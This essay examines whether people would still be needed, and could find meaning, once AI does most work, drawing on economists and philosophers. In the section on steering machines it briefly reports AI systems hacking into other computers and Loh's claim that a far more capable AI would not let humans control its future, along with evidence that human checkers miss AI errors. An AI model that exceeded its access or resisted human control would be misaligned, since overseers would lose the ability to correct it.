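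Smith also expects AI's time to stay expensive, because a richer society will keep finding new uses for it. There is some evidence for this. Patel noted in a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available. But Trammell pointed out that the value of a given amount of computing had roughly halved every 18 months for decades. A few years of high rents are weak evidence that this decline has ended for good.

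### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, works out what happens when computing keeps growing. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, using machinery for physical work. He also assumes that the amount of computing is finite at any time but grows without limit, while the number of people stays the same.

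Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which he calls "bottleneck" work, is what the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. If the amount stayed fixed, its value would rise without limit. Energy and food production are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely valuable. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples, and adds that academic economics may belong here too.

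Machines eventually take on all the essential work. If people alone produced food, for example, the supply of food would stop growing while the supply of everything else increased, and it would become worthwhile to use some computing for farming. Ricardo's principle allows this. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the small one can specialise but can't supply enough of its good, so the large one has to produce both. In the town with the designs and lessons, one teacher can't meet a demand for a million lessons, so the machine teaches as well.

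Once machines can do a job, the cost of computing caps the wage:

wage ≤ price of computing × amount of computing that replaces the worker

If a machine can do an hour of a person's teaching in six minutes, the person can't earn more per hour than six minutes of machine time costs, because an employer who had to pay more would use a machine instead. People who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than the cost of the machine time needed to replace them, because otherwise automating their work would be worthwhile.

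The cap also limits the share of all income that goes to workers. Let Q be the total amount of computing and H the amount that could replace everybody's work. Then

labour's share of income ≤ H / (Q + H)

If Q equals H, workers receive at most half of all income. If Q is 99 times H, they receive at most 1%, and their share approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. By those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as the computers, so the limit is a long way off.

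Wages don't have to fall when labor's share of income does. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would produce and earn as much as they did before AI. If the economy is efficient, moving them there can't increase total output, so they must already be producing at least that much outside the zone. Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Some workers could still lose a lot, particularly if a new AI system suddenly took over the last task that only they could do.

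Restrepo ends by noting that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in his model "we would not be missed." If workers received 1% of income, output would fall by only about half a percent. But the model also implies that this loss would be at least half of everything people produced before AI, because total wages are at least as high as they were then. People in the model still contribute as much as they ever did, and their share is small because machines contribute vastly more.

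### Where the model might go wrong

Whether that contribution would still matter to anyone depends on an assumption that Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider too strong. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the labour and computing doubles output. He also uses output to measure how well off consumers are, so his model doesn't allow for people having enough of something. A student with unlimited machine lessons might not care about ten more, and then the person's contribution would shrink in absolute terms as well.

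The assumption of constant returns also leaves out materials such as rare earth minerals, which neither workers nor computers can readily produce. Restrepo accepts that the argument about the zone without AI fails if workers there must compete for land or other scarce resources. He replies that AI would help expand the supply and that people own the land as well as their labour, though the second point is less reassuring for people who own no land.

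Computing may not keep growing as the model requires. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would keep working if computing levelled off and some tasks still took a great deal of computing to automate. People would also keep working if machines could never do some essential physical task with any amount of computing.

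Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no AI, but today's economy is already partly automated, so full automation might still leave workers worse off than they are now. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

Of these objections, slow growth in computing would keep people needed for longer, while scarce land and customers who already have enough would make human work worth less. The model is therefore better evidence about what would follow from abundant computing than about whether computing will become abundant.

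### Work that people value because a person does it

Some customers want a person to do the work, even if a machine could do it better. Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses this case to argue that people will spend more on human services as machines make other things cheap. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas expects the same to happen with manufactured goods, with more spending on teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople.

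Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this by asking people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-made print only 21% more. This suggests that people see AI art as easy to reproduce even when there is only one copy. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people would pay extra for a human accountant.

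Imas concludes that labour's share of income could fall but would not reach zero. Restrepo's first premise rules out that conclusion, because it implies that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. Restrepo asks whether we would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best therapists in the world, knew us perfectly and never got tired. Many people would probably switch. But a dying person may want someone else to feel their suffering, and more computing doesn't provide that unless the machine can feel.

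Trammell objects for a different reason. He expects AI to keep inventing new things for people to buy, though he thinks it could go either way. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that people would eventually have enough yurts, yogurt and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many new products, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Imas agrees that AI could keep inventing new products, and says economists don't have the data on demand to settle the question.

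This role would end if tastes changed. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind doubts that patients will always prefer a human doctor, however good the machines become. People might also come to prefer music by a machine that can draw on far more human experience than any one composer. The role could also shrink if customers ran out of money. Patel pointed out that people buy from the machine economy, but machines don't buy coffee from human baristas. The money comes back only if people own the machines or governments tax them.

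### Telling machines what we want

Even a perfect machine needs information about what people want, and each of us starts with an advantage in knowing our own wishes. Susskind lists giving AI systems feedback about human values as a task that could remain for people. Many people believe that humans ought to give this feedback even if a machine could do it just as well.

Most people would add very little as a source of information, though. A random poll of 1,000 people measures the share who support a proposal to within about three percentage points, whether the country has one million inhabitants or one billion. After the first thousand answers, the next million hardly improve the machine's estimate. The machine can't learn individual wishes from a poll, such as what I want for dinner, but my answer mostly benefits me and contributes little to anyone else.

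Better prediction would end even this contribution. An article in Scientific American suggests that AI could use sensors to monitor people's minds and bodies constantly and give them personalised advice. If the system could predict my choices more reliably than I could report them, asking me would give it no new information, and others would no longer need me to tell them what I want. I might still have the right to decide, just as Braverman argues that mathematicians have the right to decide which mathematics matters.

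### Steering and checking machines

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks AI will create more jobs than there are people to do them. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) starts from the axiom that "We (humans) should help humanity flourish." Loh observes that no intelligent species has let a much less capable one control its future, so a far more capable AI would be unlikely to let us control its future. He asks whether readers would trust their own future to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

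Loh concludes that people must stay in control in every field. Ordinary software follows instructions that people wrote, but nobody can tell what a modern AI system will do by examining its artificial neurons, and some systems have already hacked into other computers. Every point where AI could do serious damage, from banks to drinking water, therefore needs a human expert in charge. As AI spreads, there will be far more of these points than experts. Either AI companies slow down until people can keep up, or disasters force them to.

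Catalini, Hui and Wu reach a similar conclusion through economics. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues in reply to Restrepo that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what machines do, so humans "will indeed be missed".

Loh's argument gives people who accept the axiom a reason to want human control, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for it, since a company that skips the checks may have lower costs. The observation about species also causes a problem for Loh's own plan. If more capable species never give up control, it is hard to see how a less capable one could keep it. Loh quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's one good example of the less capable controlling the more capable, which is a baby controlling its mother. That works because the mother cares about the baby, not because the baby checks her work.

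Human checkers may also miss the errors. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers gradually reduced the system's reliability from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. This was a laboratory test of one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training, so experts might do better in their own work.

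A checker's value also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a checker catches half of the machine's errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 100 out of 1,000 decisions wrong, the checker fixes 50 and spoils 9. If the machine gets only one wrong, the checker fixes half an error on average and spoils about 10 decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this checker does more harm than good once the machine's error rate falls below about 2%.

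People would therefore no longer be needed as checkers if machines were reliable and demonstrably on our side, or if other machines could check them better than people can, as Lean already does for the steps of a proof. Until then, Loh's argument is a good reason to think people are needed, because a mistake by a very capable system could be catastrophic. It is a weaker reason to expect a job for everyone, since few people could learn to supervise the AI at a bank or a water company.

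### Being paid and being needed

Economists can use models to estimate whether people would earn wages and how much output would fall if they stopped working. Whether someone is paid doesn't always depend on whether they are needed. A law might require a company to employ a safety inspector long after machines had made the inspector unnecessary. A parent earns nothing for looking after a child, even though the child needs that parent.

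Restrepo writes that work gave people the sense that they would be missed, and that this connection would be "severed". The model supports the claim that the economy would grow without them, but it does not measure purpose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that economists should distinguish losing paid tasks from losing valued roles, because work also gives people a routine, an identity and contact with others. Losing all paid work would be only what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs human labour but people may still have reasons to make an effort. Wages and growth rates cannot settle whether a life without needed work can be meaningful, because that depends on what makes a life meaningful.

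## Does a meaningful life depend on being needed?

A nurse might say that her life has meaning because her patients would be worse off without her. If a machine could nurse them better, that would no longer be true. The last step of the argument claims that people in this position would lose meaning in life. Meaning is what makes a life significant or worthwhile, as distinct from pleasant or moral. A long holiday can be pleasant and harmless without adding much meaning.

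### The argument from being needed

We can write the claim as an argument with two premises:

1. A life has meaning only if the person makes a difference that other people need.
2. Where machines would do everything better, nobody makes a difference that other people need.

The argument that no life would have meaning in a world where people are no longer needed depends on the premise that meaning comes only from making a needed difference. If that is one source of meaning among several, the argument shows only that people would lose that source, and we would have to ask how much the others are worth.

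"Need" is also ambiguous. In the narrow sense, people need things done, such as a roof repair. In the broad sense, they can need a particular person, as a woman might need her husband even when he is too ill to do anything for her. The first premise is hard to believe in the narrow sense, because it implies that the husband's last months have no meaning. It is more plausible in the broad sense, but then the second premise is doubtful, because a machine that does everything better still isn't her husband. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense.

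The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a theory with something like the first premise. On his theory, one ingredient of a meaningful life is being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value in the world. Bostrom accepts that people whose efforts are redundant would lack this ingredient, but he asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good around them.

### Mill's question

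In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill described a crisis that began in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty. He had made reforming the world his aim in life, and thought this was a safe choice because a reformer can always make progress and never finishes. Then he asked himself whether he would be happy if every change he hoped for happened at that instant. His answer was "No!", and he felt he had nothing left to live for.

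In Mill's question, everything he was working for has been achieved and no work remains. If he had cared only about the results, the prospect should have delighted him. His answer suggests that his happiness had depended on pursuing them.

This is weak evidence for two reasons. Mill was already in a dull mood and took little pleasure in ordinary things, so the "No!" may have been a symptom of depression. Also, the reforms had not happened. Britain needed reformers all through that winter, and Mill kept giving speeches out of habit, but doing this needed work didn't make him feel any better or give him a sense of purpose.

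Mill's recovery is evidence on both sides. It began when he read how the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, as a boy, promised after his father's death to be everything to his family. Mill cried, and felt less hopeless from then on. A pessimist could point out that the story is about someone whose family needs him, but Mill himself explained his relief by saying the tears proved he could still feel.

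Mill worried more generally that pleasures might stop being pleasures once struggle and privation no longer kept them up. Wordsworth's poems, which he first read properly in 1828, persuaded him otherwise. He found in them a joy that had "no connexion with struggle" and that every improvement in human life would make richer. He also concluded that people become happy by fixing their minds on something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or an art or pursuit followed for its own sake. The last of these doesn't depend on anyone else needing it.

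### James at Chautauqua

In a lecture published in 1899, the psychologist William James described his visit to Chautauqua, an adult-education gathering on a lake in New York State. It had a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices, every kind of sport, and no poverty, crime or police. James had planned to stay for a day but stayed for a week, spellbound. When he left, he was astonished to feel relieved. He decided that the place was too tame, and that it lacked danger and the sight of people struggling with something difficult.

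James's reaction was about struggle, which is different from being needed. People at Chautauqua still needed each other, since somebody had to teach the kindergarten and cook the meals. James was also a visitor, and someone who had just escaped from a war might have found the same week perfect.

James himself soon came to distrust it. From the train to Buffalo he saw a workman high on an iron structure and realised that he had been looking at life as a spectator. He had missed the courage that people show every day in mines, on freight trains and on building sites.

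James argued later in the lecture that a life becomes significant when someone combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it, so hard work alone isn't enough. A violinist who practises for years to play one piece well could meet this standard even if nobody needs another violinist. But James also thought it matters what a person's courage accomplishes, so on his view a world in which effort had no useful results would probably be missing something.

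### Nozick's machines

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) presented the best-known thought experiment about what people want besides pleasant feelings. He imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. You would choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know they were artificial. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

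Robert Nozick expected people to refuse a life spent floating in a tank, connected to a machine that gave them any experience they wanted. He suggested three reasons. We want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

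Nozick added that everyone else can plug into the experience machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people. Anyone who still refuses must have a reason other than being needed. If refusing is reasonable, something matters besides pleasant experiences and being needed, which counts against the first premise.

Nozick then imagined a transformation machine, which turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce". If you would have spent ten years restoring a polluted river, the result machine restores it today exactly as you would have. You would have no reason to complain if all you wanted was a clean river. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us, and suggested that we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

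A superintelligence would go further than the result machine, because it would restore the river better than you would. You could still restore it yourself, but the river would be dirtier. Nozick didn't discuss how much worse a result we should accept to live our own lives, particularly when other people depend on the river for drinking water.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

The second premise is most likely to be true in Bostrom's post-instrumental world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. He distinguishes two stages of losing our usefulness. One is shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs human labour. Bostrom considers this a "relatively superficial" problem that people could address by developing a culture of leisure, with education that prepares them for hobbies, conversation and the arts instead of jobs.

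In deep redundancy, people don't need to make an effort even for their own benefit. Tiny robots keep their bodies fit while they sleep, so they don't need to exercise. AI can edit their brains to add a language or a skill, so they have no practical reason to study. Arena Magazine's review of *Deep Utopia* notes that many activities we think of as valuable in themselves are partly a means to something else, and lose their appeal when they stop being useful. Someone who loves running might love it less if it no longer made them fitter.

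Deep redundancy requires much more advanced technology. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom said that adding a skill directly to the brain would mean reading perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, working out what they encode, and changing them without damaging the rest of the mind. He thought this would take a mature superintelligence. Until then, the best way to learn is to read, think and practise.

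Even in Bostrom's world, the second premise has exceptions. The Independent mentions a child's drawing for a parent. An AI could draw better, but the parent wants a drawing by the child.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a stranger exception. One person promises to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, so the climb makes a real difference to somebody, and a robot can't climb in the second person's place. Alexander finds this gimmicky, because the first person created the need just so that someone could meet it. A footballer whose town cares about winning is a more natural version.

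Alexander considers increasingly strict requirements for a meaningful life, ending with a unique and interesting contribution that directly affects many living people. Perhaps nobody could make one in Bostrom's utopia, but most people don't make one now. A standard of meaning strict enough to rule out every life in that utopia may also rule out most lives today.

### Being replaceable and being worse

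Suppose a swimmer saves a drowning man while a second, equally good swimmer stands ready on the bank. We can measure the difference the first swimmer makes as

difference = outcome if the swimmer acts − outcome if the swimmer doesn't act

which is zero, because the man would have survived anyway. Yet he needed help, and the first swimmer gave it. Few people would tell the swimmer that the rescue meant nothing.

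Much of today's work would still get done if the person doing it left. A hospital that loses a good doctor usually hires another, so the number of patients who are better off because of one doctor is often much smaller than the number that doctor treats. If meaning depended on that difference, many doctors would have less meaningful lives than they think. It is more plausible that meeting a real need is enough, even if someone else could have met it. In that case, helping people would still be meaningful if machines could do it too.

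The argument is harder to answer when a person would do the job worse. Suppose a surgeon saves 95 out of 100 patients and a robot would save 99. The surgeon saves 95 people who would die without an operation, but four more patients die than if the robot had operated. If the robot is free and available, as it would be in a post-instrumental world, she can keep operating only by exposing her patients to an unnecessary risk of death.

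The surgeon's motives also raise a problem. Her work is admirable partly because she cares about her patients, but a surgeon who cares about them would let the robot operate. If she operates anyway to give her own life meaning, she is no longer putting them first. This kind of service would disappear from the post-instrumental world because good people would give it up.

Comparative advantage doesn't help the surgeon, because it depends on machine time being scarce. Once there are enough machines for every patient, nobody gains anything when a person takes over an operation.

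### The robot parent

Bostrom applies this problem to raising children. He imagines a robot that teaches better than a parent, never loses patience and cares for the child perfectly. Parents might then be "slightly harming" their children whenever they did the parenting themselves.

Bostrom told Bi that relationships are one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. A robot might do everything a father does, but replacing him would lose the value of continuing his existing relationship with the child. This could be a loss even if the robot looked exactly like him and nobody noticed the change. Nozick made a similar point in 1989 about a man whose spouse and children only pretend to love him. The man's life feels wonderful to him, but few of us would want such a life for our own children.

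This reply works best for a child who already knows her father. A newborn has hardly any relationship to continue. If robots raised every child from birth, they would break no existing bonds, so a defender of human parents has to show that such a bond with a person is good for a child.

A second reply is that "harming" may be the wrong word. Some parents today live next door to people who are more patient and read stories better. Nobody thinks these parents harm their children by keeping them at home, because we expect parents to be good enough, not to provide the best care available. But this depends on how large the difference in care is. If a child has a burst appendix, a father who insists on doing the surgery himself certainly does harm. Reading a bedtime story badly doesn't do that kind of harm, and the child may well prefer his version.

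Parents could therefore hand over the medical care and still read the stories. The case is harder if a child would be much better off with the robot overall, even counting everything the child gets from having a human parent. Bostrom's example doesn't show that this would ever happen. If it did, parents who put their children first would have a strong reason to step aside, and by doing so they would lose one of the most common sources of meaning.

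### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation threatens meaning at work well before machines do everything. They think four things affect how great an achievement is:

- the value of the result
- how far the result is due to the person and not to luck
- how much effort, time or sacrifice the person put in
- whether the person chose to do it

Automation can reduce the first three. For example, a translator who used to translate novels may now correct a machine's drafts. The novels may be as good as before, but the translator is responsible for less of each one and puts less into it. Danaher and Nyholm call this loss an achievement gap. Supervising the machine doesn't necessarily close the gap. The programmers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, could take credit for building it, but not for its individual moves, which surprised them.

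In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter objects that the thesis is ambiguous. It could mean that automation can create achievement gaps in particular jobs (the weak version), or that automation reduces the possibilities for achievement overall (the strong version). The translator's case supports only the weak version, because the translator might use the time saved to write a novel.

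The theory of achievement also challenges the idea that a meaningful life depends on being needed. Danaher and Nyholm accept that winning a Go championship is an achievement, even though the result is neither good nor bad for the world. If achievements give life meaning, some of that meaning doesn't depend on anyone needing the result. But they add that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Someone who spends a month adding up figures that a calculator could add in a second has not achieved much, so difficult hobbies may not easily replace needed work.

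### Discovery

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread about the day when machines do all the work. He grew up thinking of scientists as heroes and of discoveries as the great prizes of life. But only one person or group can be the first to discover something. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, Roald Amundsen's flag was already there, and Scott wrote of having arrived "without the reward of priority". AI could leave everyone in Scott's position, reaching discoveries that a machine has already made.

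Mill had a similar worry about music during his crisis. He reasoned that there are only so many ways to combine notes, and that composers must already have found most of the beautiful combinations. Composers have kept finding new ones in the two centuries since, though a superintelligence might use them up faster.

Lederman argues that being first doesn't matter much in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he relieved an enormous amount of human suffering and the alien didn't. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself.

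The example is convincing that being first doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that only the consequences matter. A second Fleming who found the alien's notes and followed them would save just as many lives, but most of us would think he had achieved less. Working something out for oneself seems to have value even if somebody else did it first.

The example also gives less comfort about AI than it might seem to. Fleming's life keeps its value even though the alien discovered penicillin first, because people still lacked the drug until he found it. If AI could already make a drug, someone who rediscovered it would still have the joy and the understanding, but nobody would need the discovery, so it wouldn't save anyone.

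### The hard-line pessimists

Lederman thinks that service, by which he means work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, is good in itself in a way that discovery isn't. He therefore accepts that the end of needed work would be a real loss. Hard-line pessimists go further and think nothing could make up for that loss, so humanity would be worse off on balance.

Lederman finds the pessimists' view in *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the modern use of the word "robot". The manager of a robot factory promises an end to poverty and to the degradation of labour. The engineer Alquist answers that there was "something good in service" and some virtue in toil. Lederman finds a more elaborate version in Karl Marx's 1844 notebooks. Marx argues that when we produce something that meets another person's needs, we recognise that person in ourselves and so become fully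 conscious of what we are. On this view, a world without needed work would prevent people from fully realising their nature.

The pessimists could support their view by comparing service with friendship. Good meals can't make up for having no friends, because friendship gives us something that meals don't. If service is like this, no amount of art, travel or pleasure would replace it. Someone who loses a job today can usually find another way to be useful, but in a post-instrumental world nobody could.

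Lederman replies first that most work is bad. Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China, wrote a post in 2021 called "Lying Flat is Justice" about giving up work to read philosophy and do as he pleased, and it resonated with overworked young people. This is a good point about jobs but a weaker one about service, since a factory worker may hate a job precisely because it doesn't feel like helping anyone. Marx also thought most factory work was miserable, but he wanted to change the work so that people could find themselves in it.

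The second reply is stronger. Lederman asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it takes away our chance to be heroes. Suppose a cancer specialist could end all cancer by pressing a button. She obviously ought to press it, even if that left her with nothing to do.

A pessimist can agree that she should press it and still say that her own life would become less meaningful. She would be making a sacrifice, as people sometimes should. But to show that humanity would be worse off on balance, the pessimist has to say that the specialists lose more than the patients gain. That is very hard to believe about cancer, but easier to believe about small needs, such as a neighbour's broken fence, where having someone come round to help may be worth more than a perfect fence.

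### Grief for a world that needed us

Lederman doesn't think these arguments should make the dread go away. The first comparison he considered was William Shanks, who calculated 707 digits of pi by hand and published them in 1873, with almost 200 of them wrong. Shanks also spent years on a table of reciprocals of prime numbers that a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand.

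He found a closer comparison in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Chestnuts were once so important there that the dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge. Every hundred yards of one path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people no longer speak the dialect, and they drive up too fast to name the places. The old people miss this world but don't wish to go back fifty years to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

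Lederman concludes that people can reasonably grieve for something even when the world is better on balance without it. A world where human work is no longer needed could be much better than ours, and people who built their lives around work could still be right to mourn its loss. So we can't tell from the strength of their grief whether the world has become worse.

He also expects to lose something that has little to do with being needed. He feels part of humanity's efforts to advance knowledge and improve the world. He calls his own field a backwater and doesn't follow all the details of the most important work, but he understands enough to feel that it is partly his. If machines did that work and people could no longer understand it, he would no longer feel part of it.

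Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, gives another reason to take the loss seriously. Scripter argues that what gives a person's life meaning depends on their history, so the other sources optimists often point to, such as family, hobbies or civic life, may not make up for the one that person has lost. Similarly, a widower may know he could marry someone else, but that doesn't replace his wife.

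This is compatible with Lederman's conclusion, because the world as a whole can improve even if some people suffer losses that nothing makes up for. Lederman expects the next generation to have no such difficulty. They might be happy, but that wouldn't prove they had lost nothing, since people who never learned the dialect can't easily tell what it was like to speak it. People who grew up valuing work may overrate it for the same kind of reason.

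### What imagined worlds can establish

Bostrom compares his utopia to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions can separate values that normally come together. Usually the person who helps also gets the satisfaction, the credit and the good result, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. Nozick's machines separate them. If we still care about doing something when the result is guaranteed, we care about more than the result. The thought experiment works even if the technology is impossible.

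The reasons for people's reactions are harder to identify. According to *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), Nozick's passage may work like a Rorschach test, because readers find different arguments in it. Some people may also refuse to plug into the machine because they dislike change and are attached to a familiar life. For the same reason, someone who learned that they had been in such a machine all along might prefer to stay.

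Showing that we value something also doesn't show how much it is worth. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, accepts that immense pleasure and beauty might compensate for a lack of meaning. But to know whether they would, we need a way to weigh them against meaning, and Bostrom doesn't defend one. Lederman judges that love, friendship and art would more than make up for the loss of work, but doesn't defend a way to weigh them either.

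People may be unable to picture the world they are judging. Alexander wasn't sure he could write a story about people in Bostrom's utopia whose lives readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. Dario Amodei has suggested that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting. They would have been wrong, which is a good reason to distrust our own forecasts. But farmers still had plenty of work that others needed, so the comparison gives little reason to expect that people would be fine if nobody needed them for anything.

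Mill's intuitive answer to his own question was immediate and confident. But two years later, after reading Wordsworth, he no longer believed that a world without struggle would be joyless.

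## Where philosophers locate meaning when nobody is needed

Mill recovered partly by reading Wordsworth, which nobody needed him to do. Philosophers have suggested many other things that could give meaning to a life in which no one needs your work, including games, understanding, friendship and the worship of God. They disagree about whether caring about such things is enough, or whether the things must also be worth caring about.

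### Wolf's two conditions

Susan Wolf thinks a meaningful life requires both loving what you do and doing something worthwhile. In a sentence Scripter quotes from *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she wrote that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it or with it. A doctor who saves lives but finds every patient tedious lacks the attraction. Someone who loves copying out *War and Peace* by hand, one of Wolf's own examples, has the attraction, but the activity isn't worthwhile.

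Richard Taylor had given the opposite answer in 1970. In the Greek myth, Sisyphus must roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and injected him with a substance that made him want nothing except to roll stones. He concluded that meaning comes from a person's own will to do what they are doing. Wolf replies that this Sisyphus would be happier, but his work would be as futile as before.

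In Bostrom's utopia, people could alter their brains until they loved whatever they happened to be doing. That would solve the problem of meaning if Taylor is right, but if Wolf is right, they would also need something worth doing.

Wolf's later wording leaves room for meaning when nobody is needed, although her view can seem to support the pessimists. In a 1997 essay she described a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when somebody else announces the same medical breakthrough a few weeks earlier, and she counted this as a way for a life to lose meaning. A superintelligence could do that to every scientist at once. But she later allowed for people who do something *with* a worthwhile thing, as well as those who do something *about* it. A pianist who plays Bach at home doesn't improve the music or add to it, yet she is actively engaged with something of value.

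### Suits's grasshopper

The best-developed account of meaning without need is about games. Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a series of dialogues in which the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer and is now starving, defends the way he lived. Playing a game, he says, is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

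- The players have a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole.
- They may use only certain means, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball.
- The players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

Lederman finds the word "game" misleading and prefers "artificial projects", because the definition also covers things like Amundsen's and Scott's expeditions to the South Pole.

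Suits then imagines a utopia in which people get any object they want from machines that respond to their thoughts. Nobody has psychological problems, and scientists have already discovered everything. One inhabitant, John Striver, wants to build houses, although he could have a finished one immediately. Another, William Seeker, wants to discover truths and chooses not to look them up. Suits concludes that both men are playing games and that in utopia there would be nothing else to do. He thinks this shows that playing games is the ideal of human existence, because we do everything else to get something that utopia already provides.

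Seeker lives in a world with something close to a perfect oracle. Suits wasn't sure that Seeker could stand it. At the end of the book, the grasshopper has a vision in which the Strivers and Seekers decide that their lives are hardly worth living if those lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that old scientific problems need solving again.

### Why difficulty might be valuable

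Getting a ball into a hole is worth nothing in itself, so any value golf has must come from how people play it. Thomas Hurka argued in a 2006 paper, "Games and the Good", that this value comes from difficulty. An activity can be difficult because it joins many aims together. A chess player might move a pawn to free a bishop, so that the bishop can threaten a knight and weaken the defence around the king. Carrying out a plan like this takes reasoning at every level, and Hurka thinks that is good even if nothing depends on the result.

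Gwen Bradford puts more weight on effort. In *Achievement* (2015), she defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces a result, even a worthless one. A process is difficult because it takes intense effort, so crossing a room can be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke but not for most people. She thinks effort is good because it exercises the will, and using the will and reason well is part of an excellent human life.

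This seems to make value too easy to produce. A walker could fill her boots with lead, and the man copying *War and Peace* could switch to his left hand. Both would need much more effort, but their lives would hardly seem much more meaningful. Hurka's version handles these cases better, because lead boots make a walk more tiring without making it more complex. But complexity can also be pointless, as in an enormously complex filing system that serves no purpose.

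John Tasioulas, who debated Hurka in 2006, defines achievement as using human powers to meet difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end" (Tasioulas 2024). On this definition, a game with a trivial goal is a poor substitute for medicine. Hurka partly agrees, and thinks a difficult activity is worth more when it also has a good goal. The researcher who cures a disease gets the value of both the difficulty and the cure, while the golfer gets only the value of the difficulty.

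According to *Against frictionless AI*, psychologists have found that people often seek out effort, although they also try to avoid it. People value a product more when they have worked for it, and they see the task as more personally significant. This supports the idea that chosen difficulty could give people the attraction to an activity that Wolf requires for meaning. It doesn't show that the activity is worth doing, because Sisyphus might also find his work more significant if his stone were heavier.

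### When there is always an easier route

A superior machine doesn't threaten games as Suits defines them, because every game already has an easier route to its goal. Trains have carried passengers to the top of Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, since 1896, and hundreds of thousands of people still walk up every year. Lederman makes the same point about the high jump, which nobody gave up when engineers invented aircraft.

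An activity is harder to turn into a game when people want its results. A researcher who ignored the oracle's cure for a disease to enjoy finding her own would be like the surgeon who won't let the robot operate. Seeker avoids this problem because everyone else can already look up the answers. So people could take up medicine or engineering as a game only if somebody else had already met the need, or if they practised on invented cases.

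Art and pure research are different, because people already value doing them for their own sake. O'Brien argues in *All Play and No Work?* (2025) that such work might become pointless for people if AI did it more efficiently. He thinks this is a harder problem than losing work that is merely useful. Someone who loses a dull job can take up painting or philosophy, but it is less obvious what a painter or philosopher should take up.

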